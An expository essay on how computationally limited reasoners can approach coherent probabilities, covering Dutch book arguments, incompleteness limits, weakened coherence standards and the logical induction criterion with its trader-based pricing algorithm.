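# How reasoners with limited computation become coherent over time, in their beliefs and possibly in their preferences

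## Why a reasoner with limited time starts out incoherent

A reasoner with limited time, whether a person or a computer program, cannot work out everything that its beliefs imply. It may accept the axioms of arithmetic and still doubt a theorem that follows from them, because it has not found the proof. Its beliefs then contradict one another, and it does not know where. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, revises them day after day, and becomes fully consistent in the limit of infinite time. Whether an agent's preferences, which can also contradict one another, could become consistent in a similar way is much less settled.

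### Coherent probabilities

Suppose the reasoner gives a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of some formal language. The sentences are precise mathematical statements, such as "7 is prime" or "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" (Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted). A theory is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if it has a proof in the theory, and refutable if its negation does. Many sentences are one or the other, but some are neither.

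The reasoner's probabilities are coherent if they meet three conditions:

1. Every theorem has probability 1.
2. Every refutable sentence has probability 0.
3. If the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their two probabilities.

The logician Haim Gaifman developed this notion of coherence in 1964. Two of its consequences come up often. First, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, because a sentence A and its negation exclude each other and "A or not A" is a theorem. Second, a conclusion is at least as probable as any premise that guarantees it. If the theory proves that A implies B, then A and "not B" exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not B) is at most 1. Since P(not B) = 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B).

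The conditions allow many different probabilities for sentences that the theory leaves open. Gaifman showed that a coherent set of probabilities is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to settle every sentence of the language at once. Theorems are true in all of those ways, so they get probability 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherence as the state that a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, when it has proved everything provable, refuted everything refutable and settled on consistent odds for the rest. A reasoner with limited time cannot complete all those proofs and refutations.

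### Dutch books

The best-known argument for obeying the conditions is based on betting. It comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who published it in the 1930s. Suppose a share pays 1 dollar if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the sentence probability 0.6 should regard 60 cents as a fair price for the share and be equally willing to buy or sell at that price.

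Suppose the reasoner assigns probability 0.6 to a sentence and 0.6 to its negation. A bettor can sell it one share in each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of the shares pays out 1.00, so the bettor keeps 0.20 without needing to know which sentence is true or what either is about. If both probabilities were 0.4, the bettor could buy both shares for 0.80 and also make 0.20. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together lose it money whatever is true.

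The bettor can exploit violations of the other conditions in the same way. If the reasoner prices a theorem at 0.90, the bettor buys a share that is certain to pay 1.00. If the reasoner gives 0.30 to each of two mutually exclusive sentences but only 0.50 to "one or the other", the bettor sells the two separate shares for 0.60 and buys the combined share for 0.50. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps 10 cents.

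The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms can be offered a set of bets at those prices that guarantees them a loss. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose prices obey the axioms. The argument needs the converse because, if coherent reasoners were just as exposed, the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to be coherent.

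The loss in this argument is only potential, because the reasoner can decline to bet or may never meet a bettor clever enough to take advantage of it. Alan Hájek points out that the same incoherent prices would give the reasoner a sure gain if the other party took the opposite side of every bet. So the 20-cent loss cannot be what is wrong with incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and on that reading the bets only reveal the fault. A share in a sentence and a share in its negation together always pay one dollar, but the reasoner has priced them at $1.20.

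### A coin and a digit of pi

The reasoner that assigns probability 0.6 to both a sentence and its negation could quickly fix this, because it only has to notice that one sentence negates the other, but most logical relations are much harder to see.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their co-authors ask the reader to imagine knowing a computer's program but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss one didn't see, thinking won't help, and one has to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, the definition of pi fixes the answer, and anyone can find it by calculating. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is logical uncertainty, and thinking alone can reduce it. Real problems usually involve both kinds of uncertainty, since a reasoner may be unsure how the world is and also unsure what that would imply.

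An ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd digit of pi, but not the 10^100th. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit to show how oddly we assign probabilities to such facts. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run. Still, 1/10 looks sensible, and someone who felt almost sure of a 9 for no reason would look foolish. Number theorists similarly assign probabilities to whether a large number N is prime. Before any tests for divisibility, a reasonable probability is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

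None of these estimates is coherent. Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose D is true. Then a long but routine calculation proves it, so D is a theorem. So is "1 + 1 = 2 implies D", because an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A conclusion can't be less probable than a premise that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of D as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, which means P(D) must be 1. If D is false, its negation is a theorem, and P(D) must be 0. Any value in between, such as 1/10, is incoherent in both cases.

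The conditions therefore require the reasoner to know every logical consequence of what it believes, which is called logical omniscience. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, people have recognised this difficulty since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it.

A reasoner that gives probability 1/10 to each of the ten digits has probabilities that add up to 1, and a bettor who knows no more than the reasoner cannot make a sure profit from them. A bettor who has calculated the digit can, by paying 10 cents for a bet on the correct digit and receiving a dollar. The reasoner's loss counts as certain because the digit could not have been anything else. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the Dutch book standard implausibly strong, since the bettor needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing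 reasoners smaller than the world they reason about, compares logic to a tree that grows from its axioms. No real reasoner sees the whole tree, and someone who has explored branches that the reasoner hasn't can win money from the reasoner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who must name odds on a sentence that is a logical truth, without knowing whether it is one. Any answer below 1 exposes this person to a sure loss, yet a confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than complete confidence in something they know nothing about. That is hard to dispute, and it is a reason not to require coherence of anyone with limited time, though coherence can still be worth approaching. Philosophers since Good have proposed looser standards.

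### Why a faster computer does not help

A reasoner that is unsure of a digit of pi can compute it. But no machine, however fast, can do the same for every sentence of arithmetic, so speed alone cannot make a reasoner coherent from the start.

In the 1950s the philosopher Hilary Putnam began to ask for a theory of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for empirical science and probabilities that one could actually work out. He thought of such a theory as the design for a learning machine. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that these two requirements conflict if the language includes arithmetic. They suppose that such a machine exists, then use it to construct something impossible.

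Suppose a program can compute a coherent probability for any sentence of arithmetic, to any number of decimal places. We list all the sentences and start with the first. Its probability and its negation's add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. We compute both to more and more places until one is clearly positive, and keep that sentence. Next we use "and" to join the kept sentence to the second sentence on the list, and separately to the second sentence's negation. The probabilities of these two combinations add up to the kept sentence's probability, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive too, and further computing will find it. We keep that combination and continue down the list in the same way.

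The kept sentences never contradict the axioms, because any combination that the axioms refute would have had probability 0. The procedure also reaches every sentence eventually and keeps either it or its negation, so it is a program that labels every sentence of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no such program exists if the axioms are consistent, so no machine can compute coherent probabilities for all these sentences. Whatever program the reasoner runs, and however long it has been running, its current probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic are incoherent somewhere.

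No computable rule can take the length of a theorem and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a program could tell whether any sentence is a theorem by trying every proof up to that maximum, and no program can do this. A short theorem can therefore need a very long proof, and any computable limit on proof length that a reasoner sets in advance will be too low for some theorems.

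For a finite list of sentences, a table of coherent probabilities still always exists, but the reasoner may not have time to find it. With n true-or-false sentences, there are up to 2^n combinations to consider, which for 60 sentences is more than a billion billion. Computer scientists commonly consider a method manageable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. For n = 60, n² is only 3,600. Going through all 2^n combinations takes more than polynomial time, and even checking whether a finite set of beliefs is coherent is, in general, a hard problem. Bettors are short of time too, so a reasoner is in little danger from a Dutch book that would take longer than the age of the universe to find.

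### Preferences, and the two questions

An agent's choices depend on its preferences as well as its beliefs. It prefers one option to another if it would choose the first over the second. Its preferences are coherent if they form a single ranking, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. When the options are gambles, the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also requires the agent to choose as if it gave each outcome a fixed score and picked the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average score. Incoherent preferences can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable by its own preferences but together leave it strictly worse off.

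Even if no reasoner can start out coherent, one might still become coherent over time. According to *Embedded Agency*, if a reasoner starts with incoherent probabilities and applies the usual rules of updating to each newly proved theorem, the probabilities generally swing wildly back and forth instead of converging on sensible values. Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent probabilities are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on the coherent value. But nobody can tell at any finite stage how far off the current guess is, or whether it is too high or too low. A statistician who relies on large samples at least knows how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. Mercier and colleagues conclude that without a guarantee of that kind, being close to coherent is no better than being far from it.

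Can a limited reasoner become less incoherent as it keeps thinking, in a way that helps it within a finite time, and if so, how quickly?

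## What to demand of a reasoner that cannot yet be coherent

To tell whether a limited reasoner is becoming more coherent, we need a standard it could meet. Full coherence is too strict, and having no standard would let the reasoner believe anything. Since 1950, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have proposed several standards in between. They differ mainly in when the reasoner must be coherent and about which sentences.

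### Respecting only the implications it knows

The oldest approach requires a reasoner to respect only the logical relations it has already found. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, I. J. Good proposed a weakened form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Ian Hacking proposed a different one in 1967. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), Pettigrew defends and extends Hacking's version.

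A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever is true, so what qualifies as one depends on which possibilities count. The classical argument counts only the logically possible ones. Hacking counted every possibility that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, even if it contains a contradiction the reasoner hasn't found. A world with finitely many primes still counts for someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many. On this view, a set of bets shows that a reasoner is irrational only if it loses money in every possibility the reasoner has not ruled out.

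Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B" but the reasoner has not noticed this. All eight combinations of true and false look possible to the reasoner, so any three probabilities are acceptable, and C may even have a lower probability than A. Once the reasoner notices what C is, only four combinations remain, and C's probability must be at least as high as A's and B's, and no higher than their sum. If the reasoner then learns that A and B exclude each other, three combinations remain and C's probability must equal that sum.

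Sinan Dogramaci objected in 2018 that a rule like this may be empty, since for any sentence there might be somebody who has not yet worked it out. Pettigrew replies that the rule still binds each person to what they have worked out. He has checked many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he would be irrational to doubt it. The reply seems right, but it covers only sentences he has already checked.

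Daniel Garber used a related idea in 1983 to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it. A scientist who was already certain of the oddity could learn nothing by observing it again. Garber suggested that the scientist learns that the theory implies the oddity, and that this logical fact should have its own probability beforehand. Learning it raises the theory's probability if the scientist had thought the implication more likely supposing the theory true than supposing it false, and lowers the theory's probability if the scientist had thought the reverse.

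Pettigrew's list of attempts to relax logical omniscience also includes Haim Gaifman's 2004 work on how a reasoner with limited resources can assign probabilities to arithmetical statements. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal imposes more and more of the probability axioms as the reasoner gets more computing power.

These proposals allow for ignorance but don't specify what a reasoner should believe in the meantime. For example, a reasoner that has not calculated a certain digit of pi still knows that exactly one of ten values is correct, so Hacking's rule allows any ten probabilities that add up to 1. Being 99% sure of a 9 for no reason is as acceptable as giving each value 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to relaxing a constraint until someone proves the implication, because the hard question is which probabilities to hold before the proof.

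A reasoner can respond badly even to a proof. Suppose A and B each have probability 1/2 and look unrelated, so the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. A proof that A implies B removes the combination where A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3, while B's rises to 2/3. If the reasoner learns that A also implies a second statement like B, and then a third, A's probability falls to 1/5 and then to 1/9. After ten such proofs it is below 1 in 1,000, though nobody has found anything wrong with A.

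*All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to show that someone who chooses which implications to prove can push a probability arbitrarily far using only valid proofs. Its real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, and learning it may make people doubt the axiom. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Sam Eisenstat later constructed starting probabilities and a method of updating them that nobody can manipulate in this way, and that converge to coherent probabilities.

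### Coherence in the limit

Another option is to judge the reasoner only by where its probabilities end up. A reasoner is coherent in the limit if the probability it gives each sentence converges as time goes to infinity, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. The possible limits are Gaifman's weighted mixtures.

In 2012 Abram Demski gave an algorithm that approaches such a mixture. The mixture comes from a process that draws sentences at random, with every sentence having some chance of being drawn. The process keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, and discards the rest. If it runs forever, the kept sentences give one consistent way to settle every question. Demski's probability for a sentence is the chance that the process keeps it, so these probabilities form the kind of mixture that Gaifman described.

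No program can carry out the process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can keep a sentence provisionally and remove it on finding a contradiction. Its estimates then change for a while before eventually settling.

Demski's algorithm shows that coherence in the limit is achievable, but some attractive additional requirements are not. Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of a true generalisation as it sees more of its instances. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, is an example, since anyone can check it one even number at a time. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors combined this requirement with coherence and a ban on extreme probabilities for unproven sentences. They defined probabilities that meet these requirements, but no program can approximate them.

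Will Sawin and Demski proved this in the same year, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they showed that a program that becomes certain of true generalisations, and has some plausible coherence properties, must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that...". The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, has this form.

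A self-referring sentence shows where the trouble comes from. Take any program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit and that becomes certain of every true generalisation it can check case by case. Kurt Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence G about this program:

> For every number k, there is a day after day k on which the program gives this sentence a probability below 1/k.

Suppose G is false. Then for some k, the program gives G a probability of at least 1/k on every day after day k. This generalisation is true, and we can check each day by running the program, so the program's probability for it goes to 1. But the generalisation implies that G is false, so coherence pushes G's probability to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1/k. G must therefore be true. Its probability then drops below 1/k for larger and larger k, so the program's probability for a true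 sentence can only converge to 0.

Not every demand can be met, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up certainty about generalisations. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof, their reasoner will never become completely sure of it, however many even numbers it checks. This looks like the right choice, because mathematicians have checked the conjecture for an enormous number of cases and still do not call it certain.

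A more serious problem is that coherence in the limit requires little of a reasoner at any particular time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, then works through all possible proofs and raises a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof of it. In the limit, this reasoner gives probability 1 to every theorem and to nothing else. It is still not coherent, because when the axioms leave a sentence open, it gives probability 0 to both the sentence and its negation. But if it switched to Demski's algorithm after a billion years, it would be coherent in the limit, because no finite stretch of time affects a limit.

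Suppose that prg is a slow program that takes a number and outputs a number. The sentences "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" can't both be true, because a program has only one output for each input, and seeing this takes no long calculation. Yet a reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still give both sentences a probability of 100% until it finishes running prg on 7. It can do the same for prg(8), prg(9) and so on. It eventually corrects each mistake, but on any given day it is still wrong about all the outputs it has not yet computed, which are the only ones it needs probabilities for.

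### Good guesses before the proof

A better standard would cover the questions that a reasoner has not had time to settle. In 2015 and 2016, researchers at MIRI worked on two parts of the problem: learning frequencies and learning logical relations.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from Benford's law. In many collections of numbers, the fraction that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

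The test uses powers of 3 that nobody can calculate. 3↑↑3 means 3 raised to the power 3³, which is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on. Each further arrow makes the number incomparably larger. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. Someone who has to give a probability that it is a 1 can hardly do better than log₁₀(2), or about 0.301.

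A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the first digit is a 1" approach 0.301 as the number of arrows increases. The program's time limit can be generous, but it grows too slowly for the program to calculate the digits. The test depends on these numbers following Benford's law, which is likely but unproven.

A programmer could pass by simply writing 0.301 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It covers any sequence of sentences whose truth and falsehood look like tosses of a biased coin to every program with limited time. More precisely, let p be the coin's bias, and let a program W pick out some of the sentences, within the time limit and without seeing the answers. Among the first m that it picks, the fraction of true ones must differ from p by less than

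c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant that is the same for every W. Real coin tosses would almost certainly stay within this margin. If some W could find a subset in which 60% of the sentences were true when p was 30%, the sequence would contain a usable pattern and 30% would be a poor guess. To pass the general test, a program's probabilities must approach p on every sequence without such a pattern.

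The algorithm finds these probabilities by brute force. For each sentence, it searches for a short program that picks out a class of similar sentences, including some whose answers it can already compute. It also searches for narrower classes that contain the sentence but have a different frequency of true sentences. It favors a probability that comes from a simple class and that no narrower class contradicts. People do something similar when they estimate a house's fire risk from similar houses, and look for a narrower group if the house has old wiring.

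The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it proves that a program can pass the general test. Its greater weakness is that Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make it satisfy the probability axioms in the limit, so it can learn frequencies well without becoming coherent.

*Inductive Coherence* deals with the logical relations. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, producing the nth one in a time that is polynomial in n. The proofs of these sentences may be vastly longer. A reasoner is inductively coherent if its probabilities meet three conditions:

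1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in a quickly written sequence provably implies the next, the probability it gives the nth sentence on day n converges.
3. Given three quickly written sequences such that, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true (without necessarily proving which), the probabilities the reasoner gives those three sentences on day n add up to a total that approaches 1.

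The third condition matters most. Suppose the nth set contains the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) is neither". Exactly one of them is true for each n, so the reasoner can't keep giving 100% to each of the first two. From some day on, the probabilities it gives the nth set on day n add up to nearly 1, even if running prg on n would take centuries.

The condition also rules out a reasoner that assigns probability 0 to every sentence until it finds a proof. If one sequence consists of theorems that a program can write quickly, and the other two consist only of contradictions, the probabilities of the contradictions approach 0. The probability of the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach 1, possibly long before the reasoner could find its proof. The conditions apply to single sentences too, because a program can quickly write the same sentence every day. Garrabrant and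 colleagues use this to prove that inductively coherent reasoners are also coherent in the limit.

A modified version of Demski's algorithm, which draws random programs and uses their outputs as the sentences, meets all three conditions. The conditions limit how many days the reasoner needs to pick up a pattern, but not how much computing it does each day, which may be exponential or worse. They also do not require probabilities to match frequencies. For a digit of pi that is too distant to calculate, they require the probabilities of the ten possible values to add up to nearly 1, but do not specify how that total is divided among them.

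### No unlimited profit for an efficient bettor

By 2016 there were separate standards for frequencies and for logical relations. *Logical Induction* replaces them with a single standard based on betting. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time. Besides those above, the properties include being right about 70% of the time when 70% sure, knowing one's own beliefs, and expecting one's later beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones. The researchers designed for only two of the 17. A program should be able to compute the probabilities, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice.

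Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker ban on Dutch books. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that a theory of logical uncertainty must take into account how hard things are to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues combined these ideas. Very roughly, their standard requires that no betting strategy computable in polynomial time can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

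This is weaker than the classical ban in two ways. It covers only bettors with limited computing time, whereas the classical ban covers any bettor, including one who knows every theorem. It also lets the reasoner lose any finite amount, whereas even a sure loss of 10 cents violates the classical ban. Someone who has calculated a digit of pi can still profit from a reasoner that has not. That is acceptable because the loss comes from one missing fact, which the reasoner can learn.

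But it must not keep losing money to the same kind of mistake forever. Suppose that on every day n the reasoner gives 100% to both "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1". A bettor sells it one share in each for a total of 2 dollars and pays out at most 1, since the two can't both be true. The bettor makes at least a dollar a day without ever running prg. The reasoner that gives 0 to everything it hasn't proved can also be exploited. A bettor who can quickly list theorems buys a share in one each day for nothing, and each share becomes worth a dollar when the theorem is proved.

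A reasoner can also lose money by misjudging frequencies. For example, it might bet each day on a new digit of pi, first the 10th, then the 100th, then the 1,000th and so on. No known method computes these digits in time polynomial in the number of days. If the reasoner is always 99% sure that the digit is a 9, a bettor can charge it 99 cents each day for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 9. If 9s come up about a tenth of the time, as they appear to, the bettor gains an average of 89 cents a day. A reasoner that gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10 offers no such opportunity unless someone finds a fast way to predict the digits.

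Garrabrant and colleagues prove that ten of the other properties on their list follow from their standard, including coherence in the limit, approximate coherence at finite times and learning of frequencies. They take this as evidence that the standard captures part of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, much as the classical ban on Dutch books gains support from all the laws of probability that follow from it. They chose the list themselves, which weakens the argument a little, but many of the items are decades older than their work. Their algorithm lacks three of the remaining properties. It does not become certain of every true generalisation, it is too slow for practical use, and it can't decide which questions to spend time on. They leave open whether it has two others, the ability to use old evidence and the ability to reason sensibly about what would follow if a theorem were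 false.

The standard also differs from the classical one in that it applies to the whole history of the reasoner's beliefs, not to a single table of probabilities. A single table can be checked for a Dutch book, but a bettor wins only a finite amount in a day, so one day's probabilities can't settle whether the bettor's profit is unlimited. Judging the whole history allows the reasoner to start out ignorant and learn from its losses. But it also means that a reasoner could give 100% to every sentence for its first million days, or any other finite number, and still meet the standard, provided that it reasoned well from then on.

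## Building probabilities that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues made the betting standard of *Logical Induction* exact by specifying what the reasoner learns each day, how much a bet is worth before anyone knows its outcome, and what information a bettor can use. They then designed a program that meets the standard by simulating the bettors and choosing probabilities that leave them almost nothing to win.

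### Theorems, worlds and prices

A deductive process is a program that reveals a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the usual example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest imagining a community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to an official database. The process is slow, and the reasoner should give high probabilities to theorems well before they appear.

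A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language. It is plausible on day n if it makes all the sentences revealed so far true and respects the logical words "not", "and", "or" and "if". "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation are therefore never both true in a plausible world, even on the first day. But a plausible world can be mathematically impossible. A sentence that begins "for every number" counts as a single unit, so a plausible world can make Goldbach's conjecture true and "100 is the sum of two primes" false. That world stays plausible until the process reveals enough to connect the two sentences or settle them.

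Plausibility is defined this loosely so that a program can check it. No program can always tell whether a world fits everything the axioms imply. But given a finite list of sentences, a program can go through every combination of true and false and find those that fit what the process has revealed so far. Each new theorem rules out some worlds that were plausible the day before.

Every day the reasoner also publishes a price for each sentence. This is the probability it assigns to the sentence, treated as the price of a share, as in a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing out a day's column separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

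### Traders and their net worth

A trading strategy for day n is a finite list of sentences, each with a formula for the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The formulas can use prices from day n and all earlier days. They can add, multiply, take the larger of two numbers, and divide by any number that is at least 1. For example, a strategy might subtract sentence B's price on day 7 from sentence A's price on day 6 and buy that many shares in A, or none if the result is negative. If those prices were 0.2 for B and 0.5 for A, it would buy 0.3 of a share.

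A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program can therefore run for longer on later days, and it can use that time to look for proofs or study patterns in arithmetic. It writes each strategy as formulas before the reasoner sets that day's prices, and the formulas then determine the trades from those prices.

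Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares in the first sentence, sells three in the second and sells one in the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. How much this portfolio is worth depends on the world:

| Has the process revealed "1 + 1 = 2"? | "1 + 1 = 2" in this world | Goldbach's conjecture in this world | Net worth |
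|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | true | true | +$0.53 |
| Yes | true | false | +$1.53 |
| Not yet | false | true | −$6.47 |
| Not yet | false | false | −$5.47 |

Before the process reveals "1 + 1 = 2", all four of these outcomes are plausible, because a world where the sentence is true is plausible too. Afterwards, only the first two remain plausible, so the trader is certain to be ahead, though by an unknown amount.

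### Exploitation

A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, its net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a reasoner that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process reveals the theorem on day 10. By the end of day 9, the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its nine shares are worthless. On day 10 it buys a tenth share, and all ten are now worth a dollar each in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead. It then gains 50 cents every day. The trader exploits the prices because its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit.

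A trader can also exploit prices with shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. The trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process reveals "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even though the process will never reveal which of them should pay. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. This is why net worth is judged by plausible worlds and not by cash received. Otherwise a reasoner could contradict itself endlessly about sentences the axioms leave open without counting as exploitable.

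Under this definition, a trader's gains count if they occur in any plausible world. Suppose the price of an open sentence falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share when the price is at most 50 cents, another when it is at most 25 cents, then 12.5 cents and so on, and never spend more than a dollar in total. The sentence is always true in some plausible world, where each of these shares is worth a dollar. The trader therefore exploits the prices, even though it may never collect anything.

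A trader does not exploit the prices if the amount it risks grows without limit, even if it profits every time. For example, it might buy 10 shares cheaply and resell them for more, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Between buying and selling, it risks more with each batch.

A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recommends the criterion to mathematicians for cases where one program must estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof either way.

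### Why trades must depend continuously on prices

The trades on any day depend on that day's prices, but the reasoner has to choose the prices with the trades in mind. A self-referring sentence shows how badly this can go wrong:

> I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents.

Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. The trader either pays less than 50 cents for a share worth a dollar or receives at least 50 cents for a share worth nothing, so it makes at least 50 cents at any price. If there is a sentence like this for each day, the trader can make one bet, wait until the deductive process settles it, and then make the next. It never has more than 50 cents at risk, and its profits have no limit. If the criterion covered such traders, no prices could meet it.

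Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares traded to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the trade. A trader's formulas can use only continuous operations. A continuous trader can still come close to the abrupt one. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 50 cents or more, and shift steadily from buying to selling in between. At 49.5 cents it neither buys nor sells, even though the sentence is then true and the share is a bargain, so the reasoner can choose that price without losing money to this trader.

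Suppose that each day there is a new sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the prices of these sentences kept falling well below 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying, and if they kept landing well above, by selling. Other traders could exploit smaller gaps. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence converges to 50 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below. They compare this to someone whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If the person becomes sure that the claim is true, that makes it false, and the reverse happens if they become sure it is false, so their confidence hovers around 80%.

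A reasoner whose language can describe its own prices needs some restriction like this on traders, because no prices are safe from the abrupt trader. Continuity is a fairly mild restriction, since it amounts to letting traders see prices with high but limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the alternative of hiding the prices and showing traders only random verdicts of "true" or "false", with each price as the probability of "true".

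### Setting prices against a single trader

The algorithm's three parts are MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker takes one trader's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing.

This is easy if the trader deals in only one sentence. If the trader would buy at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at 1 dollar, and nobody can profit by paying a dollar for a share that pays at most a dollar. If the trader would sell at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at 0. Otherwise the trader buys at some prices and sells at others. Because its trade changes continuously with the price, it does neither at some price in between.

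Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used this argument in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). They considered a forecaster who announces a probability for each of a series of events, and a gambler who bets against the forecasts. They showed that for any continuous betting strategy, the forecaster can choose probabilities that never let the gambler's capital grow. Their forecaster faces one event at a time and learns each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas a reasoner about mathematics has to assign probabilities to many connected sentences at once, some of which may never be settled.

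With several sentences, the trade in one can depend on the prices of the others, so MarketMaker cannot find the prices one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts all the prices together. For each sentence,

new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy at the old prices

and if the result is above 1 or below 0, the rule replaces it with 1 or 0. Adding a number of shares to a price makes little economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but the rule serves its purpose. With k sentences, the possible sets of prices form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule moves every point of the cube continuously to another point of the cube. A theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century guarantees that any such movement leaves at least one point where it was.

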